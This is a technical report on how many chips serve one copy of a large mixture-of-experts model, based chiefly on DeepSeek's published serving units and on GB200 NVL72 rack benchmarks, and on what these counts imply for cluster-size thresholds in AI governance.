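# How many chips serve one copy of a frontier AI model, and what that means for cluster-size thresholds

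## What a model replica is and how its chips are counted

Commercial large language models run on accelerators, which are processor packages built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's NPUs. The largest models do not fit in the memory of one such chip, so operators divide each copy of the model among several chips, which exchange data many times for every word of an answer. A model replica is the smallest group of chips that holds one full copy of a model and can answer requests without another copy. A replica of a small model may be a single GPU, but Modular's *Data, tensor, pipeline, expert and hybrid parallelisms* notes that a replica can also span several. A busy service runs many replicas side by side.

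Replica size matters for AI governance because some rules and verification proposals treat a large, tightly connected cluster of chips as a sign of training. Developers do train frontier models on such clusters, but these indicate training only if serving a finished model needs a smaller or more loosely connected cluster.

Developers of the leading closed models disclose little about how many chips serve one copy. Most figures come from hardware vendors and from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Much of the engineering literature concerns DeepSeek-V3 and R1, two Chinese models that share a 671-billion-parameter design. Larger open-weight models now exist (SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, a benchmarking site, lists DeepSeek V4 at 1.6 trillion parameters), but engineers have analyzed the older design in enough detail to calculate how many chips a copy needs.

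### How operators split one model across chips

A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for each of its tokens, the word fragments a model works with. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time. Each decode step reads the stored results for the whole conversation so far, called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), and adds an entry for the newest token. Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but decode does much less arithmetic for each byte it reads, so memory usually limits its speed. The model's weights (its parameters) and the KV cache are both held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the accelerator's package.

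Accelerators usually come in servers called nodes, which typically hold eight each. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025) gives a bandwidth of 450 GB per second in each direction for each H100 or H200 GPU within a node, over Nvidia's NVLink, and at most 50 GB per second between nodes over InfiniBand, a common data-centre network. Much of the skill in serving models lies in working around this ninefold difference.

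NVIDIA's *Parallelism in TensorRT LLM* defines several ways to divide a model's work among chips. Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices, so all the chips work on the same tokens and combine their partial results as they go. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers and passes the intermediate results from one chip to the next. This needs less communication but doesn't produce the answer sooner, because each token still has to go through every stage in turn. As a rule of thumb, Red Hat's *Distributed inference with vLLM* (2025) recommends tensor parallelism within nodes and pipeline parallelism across them when the links between nodes are slow. Data parallelism copies the model, or part of it, and sends different requests to each copy.

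Expert parallelism (EP) applies only to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each token uses a few of many sub-networks called experts. It places different experts on different devices, and EP144 means the experts are spread over 144 devices. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, each with 256 such experts and one more that every token passes through. Each layer has a small router that picks eight of the 256 for each token, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters take part in producing any one token. At every MoE layer, the chips must send each token's data to the devices that hold its eight experts (dispatch) and then collect the results (combine).

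Operators of large MoE models often use data parallelism for the attention part of each layer (the part that reads the KV cache) and expert parallelism for the rest. Each copy in an ordinary data-parallel service is a replica that can run alone, but the data-parallel members in this mixed arrangement cannot, which causes some confusion in counting replicas. vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source serving program, says that these members must run in step and synchronize their expert layers on every pass, even when there are fewer requests than members. So a configuration with 32 data-parallel members, one GPU each, that share one set of experts is one replica of 32 chips, not 32 replicas of one chip.

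### Four different chip counts

Someone who asks how many chips serve a model can get four different numbers, all of them correct.

The lowest count is the memory floor, the fewest chips whose combined HBM can hold the model. It depends on the size of the weights and the memory per chip, and an operator may never run a replica on so few chips.

The operator chooses the deployment unit, which is the group of chips assigned as a block to one phase of serving. Many operators use prefill-decode disaggregation, in which separate groups run prefill and decode and the KV cache passes from the first to the second. They do this because the two phases use the hardware differently and slow each other down on shared chips. Disaggregation complicates the definition of a replica, because a prefill unit and a decode unit each hold a full set of weights but neither can answer a request alone. It is therefore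 sensible to say that a working replica of a disaggregated service needs at least one unit of each phase, and that its size is the sum of the two.

Vendors sell chips in scale-up domains, which are sets of chips joined by the fastest, memory-like links. For H100 GPUs, a domain is normally the eight in a node, and for Nvidia's NVL72 it is the 72 in a rack. Google rents out its TPUs in slices, each the part of a larger TPU pod assigned to one job. A replica can share a scale-up domain with other replicas or span many domains.

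The serving fleet is every chip that runs the model for all its users. Its size depends on demand, so it can grow a hundredfold while the replica stays the same. Analysts often express fleet size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would provide the same computing power, but this unit doesn't indicate how the chips are connected.

*Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 72-GPU rack split into three prefill instances of eight GPUs and three decode instances of sixteen. The scale-up domain is 72 chips, but the deployment units are 8 and 16, and the smallest group that can take a prompt and return an answer is 24, one instance of each type. A fleet might contain hundreds of such racks. Because every request passes through both phases, the slower pool limits the rack's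 throughput, and the best ratio of prefill to decode chips depends on the length of prompts and answers.

In a disaggregated replica, the connection between the prefill and decode units can be looser than the connections inside the decode unit. By Mazurek and Schreiber's count, the KV cache of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 70 KB per token, so handing over a 4,096-token prompt moves about 290 MB, once. Inside an expert-parallel decode unit, their formula gives about 12 MB of traffic between GPUs for every generated token, or about 12 GB for a 1,000-token answer. This difference matters for one family of verification proposals, which would confine chips to capped pods with unrestricted internal links and a strict limit on outside traffic. A decode unit has to fit inside one such pod, but a prefill unit could conceivably sit in another if the cap leaves room for the handover.

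This report counts one package as one chip, however many dies (separately made pieces of silicon) it contains. At Nvidia's conference in March 2025, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*, chief executive Jensen Huang explained that the company's Blackwell GPU is really two dies and that Nvidia would count differently from the next generation on. SemiAnalysis, which follows the chip industry, explained that the new Vera Rubin rack would therefore be called NVL144, even though it would hold 72 packages, the same number as the earlier NVL72. Nvidia has since dropped the plan. The definition still matters to anyone drafting a rule, because a limit of 100 chips would allow that rack if it counted packages and forbid it if it counted dies.

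### The memory floor

In 8-bit form, each parameter takes one byte, so the weights of a 671-billion-parameter model take 671 GB. Dividing that by the memory of one chip and rounding up gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold the weights. The HBM capacities in the table below come from *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025), a study of how DeepSeek's design changes the demands on hardware. The last column gives the minimum for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model at the same precision.

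| Accelerator | HBM per chip | Chips to hold 671 GB | Chips to hold 1,600 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 9 | 20 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 5 | 12 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 4 | 9 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 3 | 7 |

The H100 also has 80 GB in its usual version. The 671 GB model needs nine 80 GB GPUs, but servers hold eight, so in practice it takes two nodes, or sixteen chips. A single node of eight H200s has 1,128 GB and holds the whole model with 457 GB left over. Storing the weights in 16 bits would double the memory they need, and storing them in 4 bits would roughly halve it.

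The weights of a very large model therefore fit on one or two servers, and the minimum number of chips needed to hold them has been falling as vendors put more memory in each package. If memory for the weights were the only constraint, no threshold set at dozens of chips would affect serving.

### Why operators go far beyond the minimum

The main reason for larger replicas is economic. In every decode step, a chip has to read weights from HBM, which takes as long for one request as for a hundred. Operators therefore batch many requests together so that they share each read. A modest batch is enough for a conventional model, in which every token uses all the weights. An MoE model needs a larger batch because each expert processes only some of the tokens.

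Mazurek and Schreiber calculate that if the router chose experts evenly, a batch of *N* tokens would activate on average 256 × (1 − (31/32)^*N*) different experts in a layer. One token activates 8 experts, a batch of 32 activates about 163, and a batch of 128 activates about 252 of the 256. At that point the chips must read nearly the entire model at every step, while each expert processes only about four tokens on average.

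How many tokens an expert gets follows from the share of experts that each token uses. With 8 of 256 active, the average is

tokens per expert = (requests per GPU × number of GPUs) × 8/256 = (requests per GPU × number of GPUs) / 32

since each request contributes one token per decode step. With 64 requests per GPU, a replica of 8 GPUs gives each expert 16 tokens. A replica of 144 GPUs, the size of one of DeepSeek's disclosed decode units, gives each expert 288.

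Whether 288 tokens per expert is a lot depends on the chip's ridge point, the number of arithmetic operations per byte read at which its arithmetic units rather than its memory become the limit. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* puts it at about 206 for the H200 and 281 for the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic. At that precision an expert performs roughly one operation per byte of weights for each token it handles (a multiplication and an addition for every two-byte weight), so the ridge point is also roughly the number of tokens per expert needed to use the chip's full arithmetic capacity. Sixteen tokens use under a tenth of an H200's capacity, and 288 are enough for either chip. The number of tokens needed stays the same with 8-bit weights, because the chip computes twice as fast and each weight takes half the bytes. At 64 requests per GPU, an operator reaches the ridge point with about 103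 H200s or 141 B200s. Doubling the requests per GPU would halve both numbers.

Strictly, then, the total batch counts, but memory prevents an operator from simply putting more requests on eight GPUs instead of buying more. The matrix sizes that Mazurek and Schreiber list imply that one expert takes about 44 MB, and that the attention weights, which every GPU needs in full under data-parallel attention, take about 11 GB. Each of the eight GPUs holds 32 experts in each of 58 layers, or 82 GB. Adding the attention weights leaves about 48 GB on an H200, before counting the memory the serving program needs. A request with 4,096 tokens of context needs about 290 MB of KV cache, so about 165 requests fit on each GPU. Even with the memory full, that gives each expert 41 tokens, a fifth of what the H200 can use. The number falls in proportion as conversations get longer.

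Spreading the experts across more GPUs eases this. On 144 GPUs, each GPU needs to hold at most two of the 256 experts per layer, about 5 GB in all. That leaves around 124 GB on an H200, enough for some 430 such requests. Most of the gain comes by 64 GPUs, where the experts take up about 10 GB per GPU. Beyond that size, as Mazurek and Schreiber point out, the duplicated attention weights can take more memory than the experts, and adding GPUs does not shrink them.

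Larger replicas can also answer faster. An H200 reads 4.8 TB per second, so it takes 17 milliseconds per token to read 82 GB of expert weights and one millisecond to read 5 GB. DeepSeek's explanation of its serving system, reposted as *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), makes the same two points, that expert parallelism raises throughput by enlarging the batch and lowers latency by leaving each GPU fewer experts to read. Mazurek and Schreiber reproduce measurements by the AI search company Perplexity that agree with the direction of the argument. Throughput per node rose as Perplexity added nodes to a DeepSeek deployment.

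All of this concerns cost and speed. An operator limited by some rule to a single node of H200s could still serve the model, but at a higher price per token. Operators can use fewer chips than is economically sensible, but not fewer than the memory floor.

### What stops replicas from growing

The most obvious drawback is communication time. By Mazurek and Schreiber's formula, 64 requests per GPU produce about 0.76 GB of traffic per GPU at every decode step. This amount does not rise with the size of the group, but the share that has to leave the node rises from half on two nodes to 94% on eighteen. On eighteen nodes, sending that share over 50 GB/s InfiniBand takes about 14 milliseconds per token, which offsets nearly all the time saved on reading weights. If 450 GB/s links reached every GPU, it would take under two milliseconds. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* finds a gap of similar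 size for newer hardware with 128 requests per GPU. A single dispatch or combine takes 151.8 microseconds over a slower fabric and 17.65 over a fast one, and DeepSeek's model requires 116 of these operations for each token.

The operator can hide much of the communication delay by splitting the batch in two and having the chips compute on one half while the other half's data is in transit. Each step then takes roughly as long as the slower of computation and communication, instead of the sum of the two. Wide expert parallelism over ordinary InfiniBand is workable only because of this overlap, which means a large replica does not need a large scale-up domain. But the overlap can hide only as much communication time as there is computation time.

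Uneven demand for experts is harder to eliminate through engineering, and it slows the whole group because every GPU waits for the busiest one at each layer. Differences in demand tend to average out when a GPU holds 32 experts per layer, but not when it holds one or two. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* compares, in simulation, one 256-GPU replica with one expert per GPU at each layer and eight 32-GPU replicas with eight experts per GPU at each layer. Under strongly skewed demand, the load imbalance of the large replica was 6.13 times that of the small ones.

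The usual remedy is to keep spare copies of popular experts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, another open-source serving program, served DeepSeek's model on twelve nodes with 96 H100s. Mazurek and Schreiber report that the team used a group of 72 GPUs for decode and added 32 spare copies to the 256 experts in each layer, so that each GPU held exactly four experts per layer. The copies even out the load but take up memory that would otherwise hold KV cache.

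The same comparison of one large replica with eight small ones also suggests that the best size depends on sequence length. For sequences of 2,048 tokens with evenly spread demand, eight replicas of 32 GPUs matched one of 256 at the batch size that maximizes throughput, even with equally fast links throughout the large one. For sequences of 16,384 tokens, the large replica did better, even with its links slowed from 900 to 300 GB per second. Eight small replicas hold eight copies of the weights, which take up memory that long conversations need for their KV cache. These results come from simulated B200s with 16-bit weights, so the exact crossover is only a rough guide, but it is plausible that longer conversations push operators towards larger replicas.

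The remaining drawback of a larger replica is that each chip failure stops more GPUs. Every GPU in an expert-parallel group takes part in every decode step, and in most current systems the loss of one stops them all. A fleet of a given size has the same number of faults however the operator divides it into replicas, but a larger replica is more likely to have a node down at any given moment. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported average uptime of 99.5% per node, which is about seven minutes of downtime a day. If nodes fail independently, a deployment of 40 nodes and 320 GPUs, a size the paper takes from DeepSeek, has at least one node down with probability 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. The same formula gives 9% for 18 nodes and 2% for four.

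In *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a conventional system took 348 seconds to resume serving after a single GPU process failed, because it had to reload the model and repeat its whole start-up. Their own system drops the failed process, restores the lost experts from copies elsewhere, and lets the repaired process rejoin later. It paused for 11 seconds and then for another 8. Zhang and colleagues used spare experts and running backups of the KV cache to cut a stall of about 64 seconds to under half a second, though on a much smaller model. Both are research systems, but if operators adopt something like them, a failed chip will interrupt a large replica for much less time than it does now, and they will have one less reason to keep replicas small.

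## DeepSeek's serving units of 32, 144 and 320 GPUs

DeepSeek has published two accounts of how it serves its models. Both put a prefill unit at 32 GPUs, but the decode unit shrank from 320 GPUs in the first to 144 in the second, about two months later. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes the layout for V3. The second account, published in March 2025, is an overview of the live service for V3 and R1. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces that overview. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025), its guide to the serving software it has released, links to the overview and repeats its throughput figures.

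| | Prefill unit | Decode unit, December 2024 | Decode unit, March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes | 4 | 40 | 18 |
| GPUs | 32 | 320 | 144 |
| Routed experts per GPU in each layer | 9 | 1 at most | 2 |
| Smallest working replica (prefill plus decode) | | 352 GPUs | 176 GPUs |

The GPUs are H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DeepSeek puts the bandwidth at 160 GB per second within a node of eight GPUs and 50 GB per second between nodes. Bandwidth is therefore about three times higher within a node than between nodes, compared with nine times for the H100, so DeepSeek loses less bandwidth than other operators when it spreads a replica over many nodes.

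### How DeepSeek places the experts

Each of the prefill unit's 32 GPUs holds eight of a layer's 256 experts, plus a copy of one popular expert, so the unit has 288 places per layer. DeepSeek uses statistics on live traffic to choose which experts to copy, and revises the choice periodically, for example every ten minutes. It then rearranges the experts among the GPUs within each node to even out the load, but avoids moves that would add traffic between nodes.

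Prefill easily supplies each expert with enough tokens, because every prompt brings hundreds or thousands at once. In a performance profile that DeepSeek published, each GPU processed 16,384 prompt tokens per batch, according to LMSYS. On 32 GPUs, that gives each expert 16,384 tokens on average, and a few hundred are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. A larger prefill unit would therefore gain almost nothing from a bigger batch, which may be why DeepSeek kept the unit at 32 GPUs.

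The decode unit of December 2024 took expert parallelism to its limit, with one expert per GPU at each layer. The 256 routed experts occupied 256 of the 320 GPUs, and the other 64 held spare copies of routed experts and copies of the shared expert, which processes every token. DeepSeek treated the shared expert as a routed expert that is always selected, so the router sent each token to nine experts instead of eight. The shared expert thus handled one ninth of the expert work. Spreading that work evenly would have required about 36 GPUs for the shared expert, leaving 28 of the 64 for spare copies. DeepSeek does not give the actual split.

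By March 2025, each decode GPU held two routed experts per layer, so a unit of 144 GPUs again held 288. Each GPU also held its own copy of the shared expert, so tokens no longer had to travel to another GPU to reach it. LMSYS points out that 256 experts divide evenly only among a power-of-two number of GPUs, while 288 also allows groups of 12 or 72. The 32 spare copies therefore balance the load and also give the operator more choice of unit size, including 144.

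DeepSeek also changed how it divides the attention part of each layer. In December 2024, it used tensor parallelism to split attention across groups of four GPUs, with 80 such groups in the decode unit. In the later layout, each GPU handles attention for its own requests and uses the other GPUs only for their experts.

### Two micro-batches at a time

DeepSeek splits each batch into two halves, called micro-batches, and overlaps them to hide the delay of its InfiniBand traffic. In prefill, one micro-batch computes while the other communicates, and then they switch.

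In decode, attention takes up a larger share of each step, so the halves match less closely. DeepSeek was still "exploring" the technique for decode when it wrote the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The idea was to compute attention for one micro-batch while the other was sent to the experts, processed and returned. By March 2025 DeepSeek was using the technique, with attention split into two steps and the work arranged as a five-stage pipeline.

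LMSYS reports that in the SGLang team's tests, the overlap raised prefill throughput by 27% to 35%. In decode, the effect depended on the number of requests per GPU. The overlap raised throughput by about 25% with 256 requests but lowered it by 27% with 32, because half of a small batch is too little work to use the chip efficiently. The break-even point was somewhere between 64 and 128 requests.

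### The fleet and its night shift

DeepSeek also disclosed that its whole service, running V3 and R1 together, occupied at most 278 nodes (2,224 GPUs) and an average of 226.75 nodes (1,814 GPUs) over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. The nodes processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of which came from a cache of earlier prompts on disk, and produced 168 billion output tokens.

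DeepSeek reports average throughput of about 73,700 input tokens per second for a prefill node and 14,800 output tokens per second for a decode node. That is about 9,200 input tokens per second for each prefill GPU and 1,850 output tokens per second for each decode GPU. The input figure includes cached tokens, which need no new computation. Without them, a prefill GPU handled about 4,000 tokens per second.

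These rates and the daily totals show how DeepSeek divided the fleet. An output of 168 billion tokens a day is 1.94 million per second, which takes about 131 decode nodes. The input takes about 95 prefill nodes. The sum matches the reported average of 226.75 nodes, so the published figures are consistent with each other. On an average day, the service ran on roughly seven decode units of 18 nodes and 24 prefill units of four. These were the entire capacity for two models used worldwide through the website, app and API. One unit of each kind, 176 GPUs in total, is the smallest group that can answer a request. But each decode unit needed about 3.3 prefill units to stay busy, so a balanced share of the fleet was nearer 250 GPUs.

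When demand falls at night, DeepSeek moves nodes from serving to research and training. The average number of nodes in service was 51 below the peak, so on average about 410 GPUs were free for other work. DeepSeek does not specify what it runs on them, and "training" could mean anything from small experiments to part of a large run. But the practice makes it very hard to tell a serving cluster from a training cluster by its hardware, because the same nodes, on the same network, do both within a day.

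### Why the decode unit may have shrunk

DeepSeek gives no reason for going from 320 GPUs to 144. Its figures do suggest several, and they are compatible with one another.

The 320-GPU unit appears to have had too few requests per GPU. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the batch size per expert as "usually within 256 tokens". An expert receives on average one token for every 32 requests in the unit, so 256 tokens correspond to about 8,200 simultaneous requests, or 26 per GPU. In the later 144-GPU unit, each decode node produced 14,800 tokens per second and each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a node must have been working on 670 to 740 requests at once. That is about 88 per GPU and between 12,000 and 13,300 in the unit. The 144-GPU unit therefore handled about 50% more requests than the 320-GPU unit, and each expert received about 400 tokens per step.

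If the SGLang measurements carry over to DeepSeek's system, splitting the batch in two for overlap would probably have slowed decode at 26 requests per GPU but could speed it up at 88. DeepSeek may have had to pack more requests onto fewer GPUs to make two micro-batches worthwhile.

Memory may have limited the earlier layout. When tensor parallelism splits DeepSeek's type of attention among several GPUs, each GPU needs its own copy of the compressed KV cache. Both vLLM and LMSYS give this as a reason to use data parallelism instead. With groups of four GPUs, 320 GPUs would have stored only as many different conversations as 80 GPUs can without duplication. An H800 has 80 GB of memory, and the weights would have left about 75 GB of it free in the earlier layout and about 61 GB in the later one. After accounting for duplicates, the 320 GPUs would have had 6 TB for distinct conversations, compared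 with almost 9 TB for the 144. This estimate assumes full duplication in decode, which DeepSeek does not confirm.

Placing one expert on each GPU instead of two would have gained little speed. The second expert adds about 2.6 GB of weights to read, which takes half a millisecond at the memory speed of an H200 and somewhat longer on an H800. Even if the GPU reads these weights separately for each micro-batch, the added time is small compared with the 45 to 50 milliseconds that each token took to reach the user. Having two experts per GPU also makes the load easier to balance, since the operator can pair a heavily used expert with a lightly used one.

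The remaining reasons are operational. The average decode load of 131 nodes would have filled only just over three 40-node units, shared between two models. Shutting one down for the night would have removed almost a third of the decode capacity at once. With 18-node units, the operator can follow demand more closely, and a failed node interrupts fewer users.

Of these explanations, the one about requests per GPU has the best support, because it follows from DeepSeek's numbers for both dates. Another possibility is that the 320-GPU unit was designed for a service that was just starting, while the overview describes one under heavy load. The technical report came out in the same month as the model. Either way, the optimum changed by more than a factor of two while the model's architecture and the type of GPU stayed the same. A regulator who set a threshold just above the replica size disclosed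 in December 2024 would have found it far too high by March.

### How V3's training compares

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, also with eight GPUs per node and InfiniBand between nodes. The serving fleet was about as large, with 9% more GPUs at its peak and 11% fewer on average.

In the training cluster, DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight nodes. Each GPU held four experts from a given layer, compared with two in the 144-GPU decode unit of March 2025 and at most one in the earlier 320-GPU unit. The 144-GPU unit spread each layer's experts over 2.25 times as many GPUs as training did, and the 320-GPU unit over five times as many.

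DeepSeek also moves tokens between GPUs the same way in prefill as in training, over InfiniBand to the right node and then over NVLink to the right GPU. In training, it also limited each token to experts on at most four nodes, and it overlapped communication with computation because the two would otherwise have taken about equal time. Someone who observed only the expert traffic inside one group of 64 or 144 GPUs could not tell from the group's size whether it was training or serving a model.

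Training and serving differ at a larger scale. Training used 16 pipeline stages of 64 GPUs each, so one full copy of the model spanned at least 1,024 GPUs, around seven times as many as a decode unit. All 2,048 training GPUs also worked on one job and had to combine their results at every step. The serving fleet had some 30 units that ran independently, except that prefill units passed KV cache to decode units. DeepSeek could have placed groups of 176 GPUs in a dozen buildings and served the same users, but it could not have divided the training run that way without changing how it trained.

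Over time, serving also used more computing power than training did. The full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, including 2.664 million for pre-training, which took about 54 days on the whole cluster. Serving used about 43,500 GPU-hours on an average day, so after 64 days at that rate it would have used as much GPU time as the training run. The training figure leaves out research and experiments before the final run, so it understates the computing power used to develop the model.

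### Reproductions on H100s and H200s

Other engineers have since built similar systems with open-source software, which provides some check on DeepSeek's account. The best documented is the SGLang team's deployment on 96 H100s, or twelve nodes. The team ran a decode group of nine nodes (72 GPUs) and a copy of DeepSeek's four-node prefill unit (32 GPUs). A working replica with both would need thirteen nodes, or 104 GPUs, which is one node more than the cluster had. LMSYS explains that the team measured each phase separately and assumed unlimited capacity for the other. The results are credible as rates for each phase, but the two groups did not run side by side.

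In prefill, each node processed 50,302 tokens per second for prompts of 4,096 tokens, about 20% less than in DeepSeek's published profile. Simulating a perfectly balanced load across the experts closed most of the gap. DeepSeek's live service processed 32,206 tokens per second per node, excluding cached tokens. This is roughly half the rate in its own profile, so such benchmarks overstate a live fleet's throughput. The table compares the decode results.

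| Decode deployment | GPUs in the group | Tokens of context | Output tokens per second per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, live service | 144 H800s | 4,989 | 1,850 |
| DeepSeek, published profile | 128 H800s | 4,096 | 2,325 |
| SGLang | 72 H100s | 2,000 | 2,785 |
| SGLang, adjusted to match the profile | 72 H100s | 4,000 | 2,172 |
| SGLang, older method | 16 H100s | 2,000 | about 540 |

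The adjusted SGLang result is the fairest comparison with DeepSeek. The team simulated the effects of multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts an extra token at each step, and slowed attention to match DeepSeek's profile. Throughput per GPU on 72 GPUs was only 6.6% lower than DeepSeek's on 128. The H100's faster links within each node may have helped, but the result suggests that most of the benefit of a large decode group is available at 72 GPUs.

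SGLang reached its highest figure, 2,785, with each GPU working on 256 requests at a time, but users waited about 100 milliseconds for each token, twice as long as on DeepSeek's service. The conversations were also shorter. LMSYS acknowledges that 96 GPUs restricted the team to short sequences and that longer ones would need more GPUs.

The older method in the last row of the table ran a separate copy of the model on each pair of nodes, so 16 GPUs are enough to run the model, though at about a fifth of the newer system's throughput per GPU. Group size explains only part of that difference, since the newer system also had separate prefill, better-optimized software for the experts and the two-batch overlap. But the SGLang team attributes the gain in decode largely to batches four times as large. Balancing the experts also raised decode throughput by a factor of 2.54.

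vLLM reported in December 2025 that a deployment of DeepSeek's model on H200s sustained 2,200 tokens per second per GPU, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. It used the same methods, with expert parallelism across several nodes and the overlap of two batches, on a cluster with InfiniBand that belonged to the cloud company CoreWeave. The vLLM team gives throughput per GPU and no total number of GPUs, so the result supports DeepSeek's claims about efficiency but adds nothing on the size of a replica. It does at least show that by late 2025 an operator no longer needed DeepSeek's in-house engineering to serve a model across many nodes over an ordinary data-centre network.

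### What DeepSeek has disclosed about V4

DeepSeek does not appear to have published the size of a serving unit for V4, the successor to V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active for each token, and the smaller V4-Flash. Its inference section has headings for the structure of the KV cache and its storage on disk, whereas the V3 report had headings for the prefill and decode deployments. In the V4 model card, DeepSeek enters "N/A" under required hardware and refers readers to the Hugging Face website. Others have published recipes for serving V4, which according to NVIDIA range from a single node to more than 100 GPUs. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) covers configurations of 16 and 32 GPUs.

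DeepSeek's new software improves expert parallelism by dividing the experts into small groups called waves, instead of using two micro-batches. As soon as one wave's tokens arrive, the GPU starts computing on them while receiving the next wave's tokens and sending back the previous wave's results. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs, inference ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong software that keeps these steps separate, and up to 1.96 times as fast where low latency matters most.

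The report also includes a formula for how fast the links between chips must be. For each token it processes, an expert performs 6*hd* arithmetic operations, where *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token and *d* is the expert's internal width. The token's data takes *h* bytes on the way to the expert, in 8-bit form, and 2*h* bytes on the way back, in 16-bit form. Communication can hide completely behind computation if

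chip's operations per second / link's bytes per second ≤ 6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d*

For V4-Pro, *d* is 3,072, so each GB per second of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. V3's experts have a width of 2,048, so the same formula gives 4.1 trillion. V4-Pro therefore needs a third less bandwidth for the same computation.

A 50 GB/s InfiniBand link would thus be enough for a chip that performs about 307 trillion operations per second. An H800 can run much faster than that. DeepSeek reports up to 1,350 trillion for its 8-bit arithmetic library on GPUs of that generation, which would require links of about 220 GB/s. But decode chips rarely come near that rate because they spend much of their time waiting for memory, which leaves more time for communication. DeepSeek measured V4 and found that communication took less total time than computation within each MoE layer. It advises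 hardware vendors against adding bandwidth beyond the point where it balances computation.

Other changes in V4 affect the size of a replica in opposite directions. The model has more than twice as many parameters as V3, but DeepSeek stores the routed experts in 4-bit form, so the weights take up much less than the 1,600 GB they would need at 8 bits. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro's KV cache is a tenth the size of the cache in V3.2, an intermediate version. Long conversations therefore need less memory, which weakens one of the main reasons for large replicas, although users may respond by having longer conversations. DeepSeek also dropped the rule that limited each token to experts on a few nodes. It could now spread V4 over more nodes than V3 with a tolerable amount of communication between them, or serve it from fewer because each GPU's memory can hold more parameters and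 more context.

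## Serving on Nvidia's 72-GPU rack

DeepSeek's decode units spanned 18 or 40 servers, and most of their expert traffic crossed the data-centre network, because an H800 has fast links to only the seven other GPUs in its server. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 extends these fast links to all 72 GPUs in a rack. An operator could use the whole rack for one replica, but most published configurations have decode groups of 2 to 32 GPUs, so several fit in a rack. The best group size depends largely on how many tokens per second each user receives.

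### What the rack contains

The GB200 NVL72 has 18 trays of four GPUs each and nine trays of switches that connect every GPU to the other 71. The newer GB300 NVL72 has the same links but more memory. The table combines NVIDIA's specifications with rates for the whole rack, which are 72 times the per-GPU rates in SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. A PFLOPS is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second.

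| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| Link bandwidth per GPU, each direction | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Link bandwidth of the rack, both directions | 130 TB/s | 130 TB/s |
| HBM | 13.4 TB | 20 TB |
| HBM bandwidth | 576 TB/s | up to 576 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic, sparse | 1,440 PFLOPS | 1,440 PFLOPS |
| 4-bit arithmetic, dense | 720 PFLOPS | 1,080 PFLOPS |
| 8-bit arithmetic, dense | 360 PFLOPS | 360 PFLOPS |
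| 16-bit arithmetic, dense | 180 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |

The sparse figures assume that half the weights are zero in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip half the multiplications. Large language models rarely have such weights, so the dense figures are more realistic. For the GB200 rack, Nvidia publishes both figures for 4-bit arithmetic but only the sparse ones for 8-bit (720 PFLOPS) and 16-bit (360 PFLOPS). A rule that defined a cluster by its arithmetic rate would have to specify dense or sparse, or the threshold would be ambiguous by a factor of two.

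One copy of a model needs only a small part of the rack's memory. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take about 800 GB in 4-bit form, so a GB200 rack could hold 16 copies if it stored nothing else. According to vLLM (2026), two GB300 GPUs can run DeepSeek-V3.2 in 4-bit form, and four can run it in 8-bit form. The cloud company CoreWeave reports more than six times the throughput per GPU when running DeepSeek-R1 on four GB300s rather than 16 H100s, but it rents out these racks and so has an interest in the result.

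### Keeping expert traffic inside the rack

Nvidia also sells this generation of GPUs in B200 servers, which hold eight each. Each GPU can send 900 GB per second to the others in its server, but only 50 GB per second to a GPU outside the server. The ratio is eighteen to one, compared with nine to one for the H100 and about three to one for the H800. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares the rack with these servers, using prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. Decode groups had at most eight GPUs on the B200 servers and up to 32 in the rack.

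| Tokens per second per user | GB200 NVL72, tokens per second per GPU | B200 servers, tokens per second per GPU | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
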